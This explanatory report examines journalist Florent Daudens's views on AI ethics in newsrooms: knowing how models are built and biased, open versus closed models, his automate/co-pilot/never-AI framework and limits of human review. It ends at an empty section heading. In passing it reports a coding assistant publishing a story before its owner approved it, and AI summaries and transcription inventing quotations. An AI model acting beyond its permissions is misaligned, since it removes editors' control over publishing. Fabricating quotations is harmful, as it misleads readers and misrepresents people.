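# Florent Daudens on AI transparency, ethics and disclosure in journalism

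## Who Florent Daudens is and where he has stated his views

Florent Daudens is a Canadian journalist and former newsroom manager who runs Mizal AI, a company that builds AI systems for newsrooms. Before that he was press lead at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. He specializes in generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to instructions, and much of his work is showing journalists how to use it. He has stated his views on what responsible use requires only briefly, mostly in answer to other people's questions, and apparently never in a code of conduct or a long essay.

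### Career

Daudens moved from France to Montréal at 18, he told Mozilla in the interview *At Hugging Face, a former journalist helps make AI more accessible*. Stackforce's *Florent Daudens* gives the most complete dates for his career after that. It looks like a copy of his online CV, so it is probably his own account. According to this page, he joined Radio-Canada, the French-language arm of the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, as a digital journalist in September 2008. He ran its news accounts on social media from 2010, then worked on data visualisations, video explainers and web documentaries until 2016.

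In May 2016 he joined Le Devoir, an independent Montréal daily, to run its digital news. The Quebec site Pieuvre also dates his hiring to 2016. He was managing editor from October 2018 to June 2022, overseeing ten managers and more than 100 employees. In July 2022 he returned to Radio-Canada as director of newsgathering and programming for national and international news, a post that covered the parliamentary bureaus in Quebec and Ottawa and the foreign bureaus. He left in March 2024.

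Daudens began working on AI as a manager during this second spell at the broadcaster. In September 2023 Radio-Canada launched an AI training programme that he started and led, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*. Anyone in the newsroom could take a three-hour introduction, and a group of developers, analysts and journalists met every two weeks. In follow-up "prompt clinics", staff picked a task from their own work and tried to build a tool for it. More than 100 people took the training. One clinic led to the use of AI in "En Bref", a feature on the broadcaster's app and website that gives short summaries of news stories. Daudens told the Online News Association that journalists had to make mistakes with AI to start learning. The association reports satisfied participants and time savings but gives no error rates, so its report does not show how accurate the results were.

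Daudens joined Hugging Face in April 2024, according to his CV. In *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*, an interview by Marina Adami for the Reuters Institute, the Oxford research centre on journalism, he also said that he joined "at the end of April". Newsroom Robots (2025), a podcast on AI in journalism, still introduced him as press lead in mid-July 2025. According to his CV, he left in September 2025 and became co-founder and chief executive of Mizal that November.

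In the 2024 interview, Daudens described his work at Hugging Face as helping journalists understand open AI, connecting them with researchers, and helping newsrooms use the platform. Later biographies describe the job in larger terms. ISOJ's *Florent Daudens*, a speaker page for a 2026 journalism conference, describes him as leading "AI and media innovation" at Hugging Face, as do the University of Toronto's *Florent Daudens* and the International Journalism Festival's *Florent Daudens*. The three texts share whole phrases, so they probably come from one biography that he supplied, and they count as one source.

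According to his CV, he has also lectured in digital journalism at the Université de Montréal since 2016 and coached six experienced journalists in the AI Journalism Lab at the City University of New York in 2024. The University of Toronto lists him as an instructor in AI in journalism. Mozilla credits him in a biographical note with helping to "shape ethical guidelines for AI" but does not name the guidelines. CBC/Radio-Canada adopted a company-wide AI charter, but the Online News Association, which mentions it, does not connect him with it.

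### What generative AI does in a newsroom

A generative model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, images or sound, then produces new material that fits those patterns and the user's instructions. Most lists of newsroom uses include transcription, in which the model turns a recorded interview into text. Daudens gives the example of Whisper Web, a free tool that runs on the journalist's computer even without an internet connection, so a confidential recording never leaves the machine. Radio-Canada staff also used AI to extract data and write news quizzes. In *Media Briefing*, a column for the trade publication Digiday, Davies also lists translation, background research, summaries of press releases, headline selection and the drafting of whole articles.

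Some publishers now give longer tasks to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps without an instruction for each one. In an April 2026 newsletter, Aspen Digital described a test at the newspaper group Mediahuis in Belgium. One agent may scan the feeds from parliament, another drafts the story, and others check the facts and review the legal risk. A human editor then makes the final decision. An AI-native newsroom would be one that built its work around such systems from the start.

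PMJA's *What Newsrooms are Really Asking about AI*, an account of a July 2026 session for public-media journalists, lists formatting, transcription and data extraction among the tasks they were more comfortable handing to AI. They wanted relief from tedious work but did not want a machine to replace their judgment.

That caution is reasonable because a model can produce a fluent sentence whether or not it is true, so it may invent a quotation or a date. False statements that an AI system presents as fact are usually called hallucinations. World Press Freedom Canada (2025) reported that Hugo Larochelle, scientific director of the Canadian research institute Mila, told an audience on Parliament Hill in November 2025 that journalists should think of AI as an intern who can't yet be trusted without training, guidance and plenty of fact-checking.

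Bias is harder to catch than a made-up quotation because a summary can slant a story without containing a false sentence. Models pick up gaps and slants from their training data. A newsroom that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on its own examples, may also pass on the slants of its archive. Some developers publish a model card, a document that describes a model's origin, training, known biases and limits.

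Using AI also raises the question of who is accountable for a story. A common safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks or decides before an AI system's output takes effect. This works only if that person has the time and knowledge to find errors. AI use also matters to readers, since many will assume that a person wrote what they are reading. Disclosure means telling readers that journalists used AI in a story, and how.

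J-Source, a site that covers Canadian journalism, found that large outlets such as CBC and The Globe and Mail had comprehensive AI policies, while many smaller newsrooms lacked the time and resources to develop them. These same newsrooms were deeply concerned about keeping their audiences' trust.

### The public record

The Reuters Institute interview is the most important source for Daudens's views on ethics. Adami asked him directly about ethical principles, which neither Mozilla nor his later podcast hosts at the publishing-technology company Twipe did in their published interviews. She edited the questions and answers for style and brevity, so the words are his, with some trimming. The circulating copy is undated, but Daudens mentions that Hugging Face had released SmolVLM, a small model that processes text and images together, "this week", which points to late November 2024. The interview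 is thus about two years old and does not mention agents, which take up much of his later work.

He writes a free newsletter, "AI in the News". Reletter's directory entry, *AI in the News*, counts 25 issues and labels the newsletter weekly, although the four latest issues it lists span about two months. None of those four is presented as being about disclosure. Two concern machines as readers or customers of news, and a third draws lessons from the finalists for an industry AI prize. The most useful for this report is *Six Journalists, Six Different Lines. Where Do You Draw Yours?*, from spring 2026, which compares how six reporters use AI and sorts newsroom tasks by how much of each a machine should do.

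His other first-hand statements are shorter or less concerned with ethics. In Twipe's *Value Creation in the Age of AI* (2026), a lightly edited podcast interview from February 2026, he talked mainly about agents, collaboration between publishers and where news companies will earn money. He came closest to ethics when he asked how to judge where an agent's expertise comes from, what its goals are and how far to trust it. He also gave Aspen Digital a short comment on workflows in which a reporter steps in "at the right decision points", but did not specify those points.

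His posts on Hugging Face are mostly notes on tools and projects. One praises the AI Journalism Lab's participants for involving sceptics in early testing instead of forcing tools on their colleagues. Another, under the account name fdaudens, maps the themes of more than 100 predictions about journalism in 2025. He also endorsed *Journalism in the Age of AI*, by Lewis, Zamith and Dodds, and favoured using AI to "elevate journalism" rather than to increase the pace of work. The endorsement is signed, but a few lines in a book's opening pages are weak evidence of his considered position.

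Much of the rest comes secondhand. The host's promotional description of his episode of The Media Copilot (2025), which the podcast directory PodM8 dates to 7 July, advertises a talk about trust and journalists' scepticism. The written introduction to his second Newsroom Robots episode, a week later, makes a case for open models on cost, transparency and control of data, but the wording is the programme's. In the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2025* (2025), Adami paraphrased Daudens's prediction at a Copenhagen panel that agents could become the next user interface and the death of the internet as we know it. These summaries are a fair guide to his topics but a poor basis for attributing an exact position to him.

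Sources for Daudens's views are scarce after the spring of 2026, and no English-language post, interview or talk from the second half of the year is easy to find. He has worked in French for most of his career, so French-language interviews may well fill some of the gap.

### Commercial interests

Since April 2024 Daudens has worked for companies that benefit when newsrooms adopt AI. At Hugging Face the benefit was indirect. The company hosts what he calls open-source models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, even if the training data are unpublished. By his figures, in late 2024 it had five million users, more than a million public models and a valuation of $4.5 billion. He told the Reuters Institute that most of what it offers is free and that its income comes from businesses, which pay for expert support, computing hardware and a private version of the platform for large teams.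 A newsroom that downloaded a model probably paid nothing, but it joined the community that gives the company its standing, and part of Daudens's job was to bring newsrooms in.

Daudens has a direct commercial interest in the subject through Mizal. His post on six journalists starts as commentary but towards the end becomes a pitch for Mizal's "newsroom in a box", a team of agents that handles or assists with monitoring sources, checking facts and enforcing house style. He invites readers to sign up. The analysis leads to the product because the six reporters have each rebuilt part of a newsroom from mismatched tools, and Mizal offers the parts together. Daudens says near the top that he is building a product in the field. He also writes that he does not think AI should replace journalists, that the system is not perfect, and that he wants to solve newsrooms' lack of resources.

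None of this makes him wrong, and the order of events counts somewhat in his favour. He was training journalists at a public broadcaster in 2023, before he worked for an AI company. In February 2026, months after leaving Hugging Face, he was still urging publishers to share code, telling Twipe that they could compete on journalism "but not on the plumbing". His main enthusiasms therefore do not simply follow his employer, although he may have chosen an employer that suited them.

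His commercial interest matters more for some statements than for others. When he writes that he has been "really surprised" by the results from Mizal's agents, he is describing his own product and gives no test figures, so a newsroom would want to run its own trial before relying on it. His claim that fine-tuning is "not hard" deserves similar care, because he made it as press lead of a company that offers a tool for it. His view that decisions to publish belong to people is a judgment about journalism, which editors can weigh on its merits. His omissions also need attention, since someone who sells a system has little reason to dwell on its failures or on the hours that checking takes.

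### Three values and three questions

When the Reuters Institute asked Daudens which ethical principles newsrooms should consider, he said, "The core values are openness, transparency, and accountability." He did not define them. Hugging Face, where he worked, also uses the language of openness, stating its aim as advancing "open, collaborative, and responsible machine learning". He explained accountability the least, and did not say whether the reporter, the editor, the publisher or the company that supplied the model should answer for an error.

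His whole answer runs to fewer than 150 words and is more practical than its opening sentence. It raises three questions for newsrooms: what the model is, what people still do, and what readers learn about it. He was openly unsure about the second and third. He called the human in the loop important but asked how it fits with the scale that AI makes possible. He voiced this doubt about a year before he had newsroom agents to sell. He thought newsrooms needed to be transparent with audiences but found the "how" more complicated. He was firmer about the model, saying that for newsrooms it is "always a question of understanding how your model was built".

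## Knowing how a model was built, and what biases it carries

Daudens told the Reuters Institute that a newsroom should know what data the developers trained the model on and "what the biases are that could emerge from it". A model can pick up biases from its training data. If most of the training articles that mention a certain suburb are about crime, a model may well put crime into a headline about the suburb's new school.

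He did not explain how an editor could find this out. Across other answers in the same interview, he advised picking a small model suited to the task, reading its model card, fine-tuning it on the newsroom's own material and running it on the newsroom's own machines, though he never set these out as a procedure.

### Small models and the headline example

Daudens's advice starts from his objection to the many newsrooms he saw using consumer products, presumably chatbots such as ChatGPT, for journalism. He called this problematic in several respects and explained one, that journalism is a specialised trade and needs specialised tools. He said that using a big model for everything is like taking a sledgehammer to a nut, and that newsrooms should think about the environmental impact. In a survey of 281 journalists in France, reported in *SpinozAI*, a publication of the press-freedom group Reporters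 Without Borders (RSF), 69% did not trust chatbots to provide reliable information, though 45% already used generative AI at work.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The largest models have more than a trillion. Daudens's example of a small one, SmolVLM, has under two billion. Models of modest size can do newsroom work. Attention Markets' *Private, Free, and Powerful*, a guide to running them locally, lists searching documents, annotating data and extracting information from images. Daudens built a plugin that lets journalists call models from a Google spreadsheet, for example to sort content for moderation or to pull names out of documents for an investigation. The plugin uses models on Hugging Face's platform, so the material does not stay on the journalist's computer.

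Bias is also easier to look for in a model with a narrow task, although Daudens did not make this argument. If a model only sorts readers' comments, a newsroom can test it on a few hundred comments that its moderators have already judged and see whether it wrongly flags comments in some dialects more often than in others. Nobody can test a general chatbot this way on everything it might be asked.

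Daudens says a model card includes the model's funding, its licence, any earlier model it builds on and how its developers evaluated it. He mentioned model cards when Adami asked how Hugging Face deals with copyrighted data, not as advice to newsrooms, but a card is the obvious place to look for the facts he wants newsrooms to have.

Daudens gave headlines as an example of fine-tuning. A newsroom that wants its articles to rank higher in search engines could train a model on its best headlines, and the model would then suggest headlines for new articles. AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool, does the hardest parts. The user chooses a model, supplies the examples and gets back an adapted version, which Daudens said the newsroom will own. The original model's licence may limit what the newsroom can do with the adapted version.

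A lot depends on who decides which headlines are "best". If editors pick the ones that drew the most clicks, the model will learn to write for clicks, and it may also pick up what those stories tended to imply about immigrants or the police. Training on these headlines doesn't erase what the model learned before, so the newsroom may add its own slant to the developer's. Daudens did not say how many headlines this takes or how to check the suggestions. The number matters for small outlets because, as the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, warns in its 2023 guidelines on AI in journalism, they may not generate enough data for their systems to work well.

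### Whisper Web

Whisper Web is Daudens's best example of running a model locally. His then colleague Joshua Lochner built it to run Whisper Turbo, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, in a browser. The tool downloads the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, to the journalist's computer. The journalist can then disconnect from the internet and transcribe audio on that computer.

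Daudens called this "fully confidential". That is fair of the transcription itself, but a thief or border guard who gets hold of the laptop may still get the interview. Local transcription has also stayed practical. In *Transcribing my old podcast locally with open-source AI* (ma.ttias.be, 2026), a blogger describes using a larger Whisper model to transcribe about ten hours of old interviews on a laptop in an evening, without paying for a cloud service.

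A journalist who cuts the connection still doesn't learn how OpenAI built the model. In 2022, OpenAI reported training the first Whisper models on 680,000 hours (more than 77 years) of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. It published the number of hours for each language but did not release the recordings. In the model card, OpenAI warns that accuracy varies across languages and accents, and that the output may include words nobody spoke.

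Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured this second problem in *Careless Whisper* (2024). They ran recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, through Whisper in 2023. In about 1% of the audio segments, the transcript contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence or made false claims about people. The inventions were more common when speakers left longer silences, as people with aphasia often do.

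The researchers tested Whisper before OpenAI released the Turbo version, so their 1% figure is not an estimate for current models. The study still illustrates what Daudens meant by bias emerging from a model, because the risk of a made-up quotation was higher for a witness who speaks haltingly than for a practised politician. Running the model offline does not change this, because the weights are the same. Journalists can catch such errors by playing back the recording before quoting from it, a step Daudens did not mention when he recommended the tool.

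### What "open" does and does not reveal

Whisper is open in Daudens's sense, since anyone can download it. People also call a model open when its developers have published the training data, and some expect thorough documentation of how the developers tested it. Each kind of openness helps a newsroom look for bias in a different way.

Downloadable weights give a newsroom control. mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025) mentions that the civic technology charity uses a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, to help flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow, its site for freedom of information requests. Such an organisation can test the model privately as often as it likes, and a supplier's update will not change the model it is running. But the weights are billions of numbers, and an editor could not learn how the model treats immigrants by reading them.

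Published training data can help explain a model's bias, because researchers can count how often a language or region appears and look at what the texts say about it. mySociety also experimented on a laptop with OLMo-2, whose developers publish its training data. It finds such fully open models ethically appealing because they avoid the problems of training on copyrighted material. That seems a little generous, since a developer can publish a dataset without permission from everyone whose work is in it. Few newsrooms could examine such a large dataset themselves.

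Test results are the most useful of these for detecting bias, provided the tests resemble the newsroom's own work. Hugging Face's *New AI bias detection tool for artificial images*, a post for the platform's community of journalists, describes a simple test. The tool generates ten images for each prompt and charts the skin tones and apparent gender of the people in them. In a quick trial, several prompts for doctors in India, Canada and France produced no women. The post does not give the number of prompts, so the trial suggests a bias but does not measure it. After noticing a bias in images of a Brazilian indigenous woman, one user adapted the tool to detect age as well.

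People could see that the women were missing without access to the training data. A newsroom could test a text model in much the same way by giving it the same court report several times, changing only the defendant's name, and comparing the headlines it writes. This works on closed models too. Daudens's case for open models is therefore stronger on confidentiality and control than on bias, since an untested open model may be more biased than a tested closed one.

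### Objections and his replies

Developers write their own model cards, and they have little reason to dwell on a model's faults. Daudens said Hugging Face encourages them to be transparent, which is weaker than requiring it. He added that users can flag content and help developers improve it. User feedback may catch an obvious gap in a card, but it is not an independent audit.

Small newsrooms also rarely have anyone who could test a model. When the Reuters Institute asked about them, Daudens said that a journalist without a developer can describe an idea in plain words and let AI write the first version of the code. He also recommended that newsrooms approach AI the way data journalists approached charts, by borrowing from shared libraries, tutorials and bits of code instead of building everything from scratch. He discussed shared code again with Twipe in February 2026 and added that committees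 alone were not enough. He guessed that publishers seldom collaborate because many see AI as a field in which they compete and because the industry's technical skills are too low.

The second guess weakens the case for Daudens's own remedy, because a newsroom without technical skills will also struggle to judge the code it borrows. Rouxel (2025), writing about AI in media companies, agrees with Daudens that open models protect these companies from being locked into one supplier's technology, but considers it essential that media and AI experts adapt the models together. Sharing could go further than Daudens took it. If one newsroom published its set of test articles along with its code, others could check their models for the same slant without starting from scratch.

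The best open models are also still some months behind the strongest closed ones in quality. Turing Post's *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue*, an article about the company's chief executive, argues that a closed product often combines several models and tools, so the comparison should specify the system, the task and the cost. Hugging Face has an obvious interest in that argument, but it is reasonable for the jobs Daudens had in mind. A model that sorts comments well is still useful for that task even if a bigger one can do more. But a reporter who wants help with a complicated set of accounts may have good reason to prefer the closed system.

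Daudens's other reply, which does not depend on quality, is that open source is "the best way to stay independent from tech companies", as he told Mozilla. An editor could accept that and still value a better result on a particular story over independence.

### Two European comparisons

The Council of Europe's checklist for buying AI systems turns much of what Daudens asks for into questions that an editor can put to a supplier. The questions cover which data the supplier used, whether it checked them for bias and what it did about any problems. They also cover how the supplier tested or audited the software, what problems remain, and whether the newsroom can review the data itself. The Council acknowledges that news organisations will sometimes have to rely on the supplier's own assessment of the data, because they have no part in the training.

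The Council is more definite about accountability, which Daudens left vague. It treats the choice of an AI system as an editorial decision and wants a named person, typically the editor-in-chief, to answer for the results. It does not insist on open models, although it wants governments to create good conditions for them.

RSF's Spinoza project comes close to the collaboration that Daudens recommends. From late 2023, RSF and an alliance of French news publishers developed a research assistant for climate reporting, with 120 outlets taking part. A journalist types a question, and the tool rewords it for each of its databases, which include scientific reports, laws and press articles. It selects relevant passages, summarises them database by database, then merges the summaries and highlights where the sources disagree. The journalist can read the intermediate summaries and click through to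 the sources. If the databases contain nothing relevant, the tool displays a message saying so.

RSF built the prototype on GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, because it compared well with the open alternatives at the time on speed, quality and cost. Journalists could trace an answer to its documents, but because the model was closed, they didn't know what OpenAI had trained it on. RSF chose not to fine-tune the model on press articles, the method in Daudens's headline example. The tool only drew extracts from the articles, so a publisher could easily withdraw. Removing a publisher's articles from a fine-tuned model would be much harder.

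RSF reports that hallucinations were rare but gives no count. Early testers found that the tool added too little and was not local enough, so the project enlarged the press database from 12,000 articles to 28,450 and rewrote the instructions with journalists. RSF planned to release the code on Hugging Face in spring 2025. A mirror copy of Daudens's Hugging Face profile lists him in the project's group but does not describe what he did there.

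### Questions about agents

Agents make it harder to know what a newsroom is relying on. When Twipe asked Daudens about Moltbook, an experimental message board where AI agents post and reply to one another, he raised questions about an agent's expertise, goals and trustworthiness, and about how to tell whether something is really an agent. He did not answer these questions.

A model card would cover only part of this, because an agent's apparent expertise may come from the documents it can search or from recently written instructions, as well as from the model's training. Spinoza addresses the documents by tying each of its agents to a known database. The closest the Council of Europe's checklist comes to covering goals is a question about which values the supplier optimised the model for.

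Daudens has not always applied the standard he set in 2024. In his spring 2026 post on six journalists, he describes reporters who draft with Perplexity and NotebookLM or edit with Claude, all commercial products, but does not discuss training data or bias. He also promotes Mizal's agents there without naming the models they run on. By his 2024 standard, a newsroom should ask him which models those are before signing up.

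## What AI may do and what journalists must decide

A newsroom that knows its model well still has to decide which jobs to give it. Daudens answers this most fully in his spring 2026 post on six journalists. In workshops, he asks people to sort their tasks into "automate", "co-pilot" and "never AI".

AI does all of an "automate" task, and a person reviews the output. Daudens's examples are routine monitoring, data aggregation, formatting and first-pass summaries. "Co-pilot" covers shared work, where AI drafts and the journalist rewrites, or AI checks facts and the journalist verifies the result. "Never AI" is for tasks in which "the human IS the value". He lists relationships with sources, editorial judgment on sensitive stories, voice, ethics calls and the decision to publish or kill a story.

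### Where the six draw their lines

Daudens took his six cases from articles that The Wall Street Journal and WIRED published on the same day, so he is commenting on other reporters' interviews.

Nick Lichtenberg of Fortune automates the most. He has AI draft stories from a headline and source documents, then rewrites the drafts, checks the facts and adds his own reporting. He had published more than 600 stories since July, roughly three per working day, and he also writes features without AI. Jasmine Sun has told Claude, Anthropic's model, never to write a sentence for her. She uses it as an editor that criticises her drafts, and says it makes her work harder. Taylor Lorenz uses AI for business tasks such as search optimisation but won't use it for writing or editing, because she became a journalist to help people understand the world and doesn't want AI to do that.

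The other three fall between Lichtenberg and Lorenz. Alex Heath dictates his ideas, has an agent write a draft and spends up to half an hour refining it. Kevin Roose built a team of Claude agents to edit his book but kept his human editors. Casey Newton does not write his newsletter with AI, though he is trying out an AI editor like Sun's. He also wants to do more original reporting, since AI is getting good at the news analysis he is known for.

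Daudens writes that "none of them is wrong" and that the framework "isn't prescriptive". It is meant to make people decide their own role in each task. But this is hard to reconcile with his "never AI" list, which includes voice. Heath has given his agent "10 commandments" for writing in his style, one of Roose's agents matches style, and Daudens's own company sells agents that enforce house style. Perhaps he means that writers should choose how to sound and may then let a machine imitate it, but he doesn't explain.

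His view of editorial judgment is a little clearer. In a passage quoted in Online Journalism Blog's *Many newsrooms are not optimised for what humans do best* (2026), he praised a Toronto Star investigation into the "strong-mayor" powers in Ontario. The reporters first wrote down their criteria, and a custom AI tool applied them to thousands of documents. Daudens called this "editorial judgment at scale". It seems sensible for people to make the judgment and a tool to repeat it, although someone still has to notice documents that the reporters didn't anticipate when they wrote the criteria.

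Daudens may since have come to accept a larger role for AI. According to Restructured News' *In Our Image*, he told a Copenhagen conference in June 2026 about an AI editor-in-chief overseeing teams of AI reporters. The newsletter mentions this only in passing, so it is unclear whether such an editor would also decide what to publish, which his framework leaves to people.

### An invented example: the council meeting

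Suppose a city council meets for three hours and postpones a vote on closing a library. An official says repairs would cost $15,000, and a resident talks about what the library means to her sick son. One reporter has to publish a story that evening. The table sorts the reporter's work according to Daudens's framework. He does not list transcription, but it resembles the tasks he would automate.

| Step | Heading | Error that could pass |
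|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the recording | Automate | "$15,000" becomes "$50,000" |
| Summarise the transcript | Automate | "Postponed a vote on closing" becomes "voted to close" |
| Draft the report | Co-pilot | A paraphrase of the resident becomes a quotation |
| Check the facts | Co-pilot | The AI checker finds $50,000 in the transcript and approves it |
| Phone a councillor; decide whether to name the resident | Never AI | The reporter skips the call because the draft looks finished |
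| Decide to publish | Never AI | The editor approves a clean text without checking it against the recording |

The wrong repair cost is the hardest error to catch, because every later step repeats it. An editor who compares the draft with the transcript will find $50,000 in both. Only the recording, the council's papers or a phone call would expose the mistake. The reporter can't replay three hours of audio before the deadline, but could replay the few seconds containing each figure, name and quotation.

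Nicholas De Leon, a senior reporter at Consumer Reports, covers real meetings this way for Tucson Daily Brief, a site he built in his spare time. According to The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), his software transcribes streamed meetings and drafts reports, and he checks the drafts against the transcripts, edits them and approves them. He has said the transcription can mangle Spanish-language names. Checking a draft against the transcript won't reveal a mangled name unless he already knows the right one.

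De Leon also found that intending to make the publishing decision himself wasn't enough. He says a coding assistant once published a story about planned school closures before he had approved it. The story included a school that the district had already taken off its list, and he took the story down. The assistant now needs his explicit permission for any change that readers would see. A newsroom that reserves publishing for people should therefore also make it technically impossible for its agents to publish.

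### Learning to check

Daudens says his framework works only if people understand the technology well enough to know what it can do, and can explain what they themselves bring. He seems to have held much the same view in 2023, when he started a training programme at Radio-Canada whose introduction covered ethics and machine learning as well as prompt writing. According to the Online News Association, the newsroom also built an internal library of prompts, and Radio-Canada created a post for an AI editorial specialist.

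The "En Bref" news summaries grew out of one of the programme's prompt clinics. Daudens would later put this kind of task under "automate", but the summaries still need a reviewer who knows how they can go wrong. His remark that journalists "have to make mistakes with AI" implies that people learn to supervise a tool partly by seeing it fail. That is reasonable as long as the failures happen in workshops and don't reach the broadcaster's app.

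### Invented quotations

Daudens says less about hallucination. In his post on six journalists, he recommends AI for both summarising and fact-checking without mentioning it. He asks people to review AI output but does not explain how or which errors to expect.

A scandal the same spring showed why this matters. According to *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an article in the American journalism review CJR, the Dutch freelancer Menno van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in a newsletter by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC. One post had invented quotations from eight people. The publisher Mediahuis, where Vandermeersch held a fellowship on journalism and society, suspended him.

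Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarise reports and trusted the summaries to be accurate. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The writer of the CJR article, whom he had also misquoted, replied that nobody could paraphrase words that did not exist. By Vandermeersch's account, the errors began with a first-pass summary, which Daudens lists among the tasks to automate. Daudens also asks for a review of the output, but Vandermeersch evidently did not go back to the original reports. The case also shows that long experience as an editor is not enough to make someone a good reviewer of AI output.

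Opy Morales, director of AI strategy at the Spanish-language publisher Infobae, goes into more detail than Daudens about preventing such errors. He told Aspen Digital that newsrooms solve hallucination through the workflow around the model, not through the model itself. At Infobae, he said, AI never publishes directly, an editor reviews every draft, and every source is traceable. He gave no error figures. Traceable sources are the most useful of these safeguards because they let an editor check a quotation against the original in seconds.

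### Can review keep up?

In 2024 Daudens asked how keeping a human in the loop could work at the scale AI makes possible. In his 2026 post he gives only a partial answer, that the loop becomes "tighter and faster" under "co-pilot". AI can speed up drafting, but listening to a recording or calling a source still takes a person as long as before.

The best place to look for an answer is in AI-native newsrooms, which have had to choose how much to review. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, a Reuters Institute feature that Nieman Lab reprinted, cites a database with about 30 of them worldwide. Her account relies on interviews with the people who run them. As Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, points out, the feature did not include an independent audit of their accuracy. (AI drafted Abu-Fadel's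 own article, and she edited it.)

At Journal Métro in Montréal, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud verifies each AI-generated draft before publication. In *1 an du nouveau Métro*, Robichaud (2026) counted more than 1,300 reports in the first year after the relaunch, or fewer than four a day, and thanked four other people for their contributions. At that volume, one editor can plausibly read everything. The checks matter because the AI agent's author page lists murder cases alongside concerts and roadworks, and a mistake about a suspect could do serious harm.

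Moj Kraj in Croatia works on a larger scale, covering more than 124 localities from over 2,000 sources and producing about 100 drafts a day. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, scores the drafts on factors including neutrality, and only 20 to 30 score high enough for publication. The filter is strict, but a neutral draft can still contain factual errors, such as the wrong date for a meeting.

A filter could make full human review practical for an outlet of this size. If an editor needs 20 minutes to check a draft properly, 100 drafts would take more than 33 hours. The 20 to 30 that pass the filter would take about seven to ten hours, which two editors could manage in a day. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and a complicated story would take much longer.

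Redazione Zero in Italy publishes articles without human review. Each morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gather the news separately. The system selects and writes stories according to a public charter, and other AI systems check the articles and can block them. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and accepts responsibility for the results. He has banned crime and court reporting, medical advice and dosage information. He told Kahn he had set the strictest rules where his own responsibility is greatest. His bans cover some of the subjects that Robichaud checks by hand.

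Readers can challenge a Redazione Zero article and get a response within 48 hours. Salmeri himself decides on corrections because, he says, the system "does not rule on its own conduct". The site has published four corrections, including one involving a misinterpreted fact-check. Errors may be rare, or few readers may report them, but either way a correction comes after people have read the mistake.

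At the American outlet RuntimeWire, a person decides early on what is newsworthy. Its founder, Ryan Merket, spotted a disclosure about rogue OpenAI agents in a conference transcript, judged it newsworthy and gave it to his system. The story was online under his byline about six minutes later, three hours before WIRED's. Merket says any mistake is his to fix, which is more than Daudens has said about accountability. But six minutes leaves a person little time to check a story, and judging a disclosure newsworthy is not the same as approving the finished article.

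Some specialists doubt that human review can be the main safeguard. Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* argues that oversight "does not scale with system complexity" and cannot cover news that a system adapts to each reader. No editor could read 50,000 personalised versions of a story. Jessica Davis, who leads AI products at USA Today, also thinks the human-in-the-loop model isn't scaling. According to GXpress' *USA Today’s Davis* (2026), she wants newsrooms to rely on systematic evaluations instead of a journalist's approval.

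For council reports, evaluating the system could involve running it on 50 past meetings, counting the wrong votes, names and quotations, and repeating the test whenever the model changes. The newsroom would then know where to concentrate its reviewers. But the evaluation gives only an average, which won't reveal an invented quotation in tonight's story, so a person still needs to check each story that could damage someone.

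### Flexible lines and fixed rules

Daudens leaves each journalist to decide what AI may do, while other newsrooms set one rule for all their staff. In early 2023 WIRED announced that it would not publish text written or edited by AI, not even a few sentences of background. Staff could use AI to suggest headlines, social media posts and story ideas. According to Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for* (2023), the reasons included errors, bias, dull writing and the risk of plagiarism. WIRED's global editorial director, Gideon Lichfield, had asked ChatGPT for sources on predictive policing, and every link it gave him was made up.

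Radio France's *Annexe à la Charte d’engagements et d’usages de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) bans using AI to generate text, audio, graphics or video from scratch, except for supervised material that teaches the public about AI and internal experiments that the broadcaster does not intend to publish. Staff may use AI for transcription, subtitles, archive research and data analysis. Radio France also lists the tools that staff use and those it is still testing, so its rules, unlike Daudens's framework, cover specific products as well as tasks.

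Québec Science (2025) applies its charter to freelancers as well as staff. The magazine won't publish texts written entirely by AI, and journalists may not pass off AI-generated work as their own. They may use AI to help with brainstorming, translation and draft headlines, but never as a source of information or a search engine. If an AI tool cites a study, the journalist has to consult the study independently.

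Lichtenberg's method would have broken WIRED's 2023 rules and would probably break Québec Science's. Sun's might comply, since Claude writes none of her sentences, and Lorenz's clearly would. Even fixed rules are open to interpretation. A council report that AI drafts from a transcript is arguably not made "from scratch", but Radio France does not expressly allow drafting either.

Fixed rules are easier to follow under pressure. A freelancer on deadline can look up what is allowed, and an editor can enforce the rules without knowing each contributor's own system for using AI. Québec Science's ban on using AI as a source covers what Vandermeersch said he did, though a rule only helps if writers follow it.

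But bans can also be too blunt, and they can become outdated. WIRED applied the same rule to a line of background and a whole investigation, though the risks are very different. The made-up links were partly a limitation of ChatGPT at the time, and Nieman Lab's reporter got real ones when she asked Microsoft's Bing. Lichfield expected the policy to change. A ban may also encourage people to hide what they do. Daudens recalls that a year before his post, admitting to writing with AI was "career poison" in most newsrooms.

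Setting personal limits on AI use suits people like Heath and Newton, who publish their own newsletters and answer for their own mistakes. It works less well in a large newsroom, where an editor might receive one story drafted by AI and another written without it, and be unable to tell which needs closer checking. Such a newsroom could set a few minimum rules, such as that nobody uses a quotation from an AI summary without finding it in the original, and that a named person approves every sensitive story. Reporters could choose their own methods for everything else. Daudens's "never AI" list would be a good start on those rules if he treated it as binding.

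## Telling readers that AI was used

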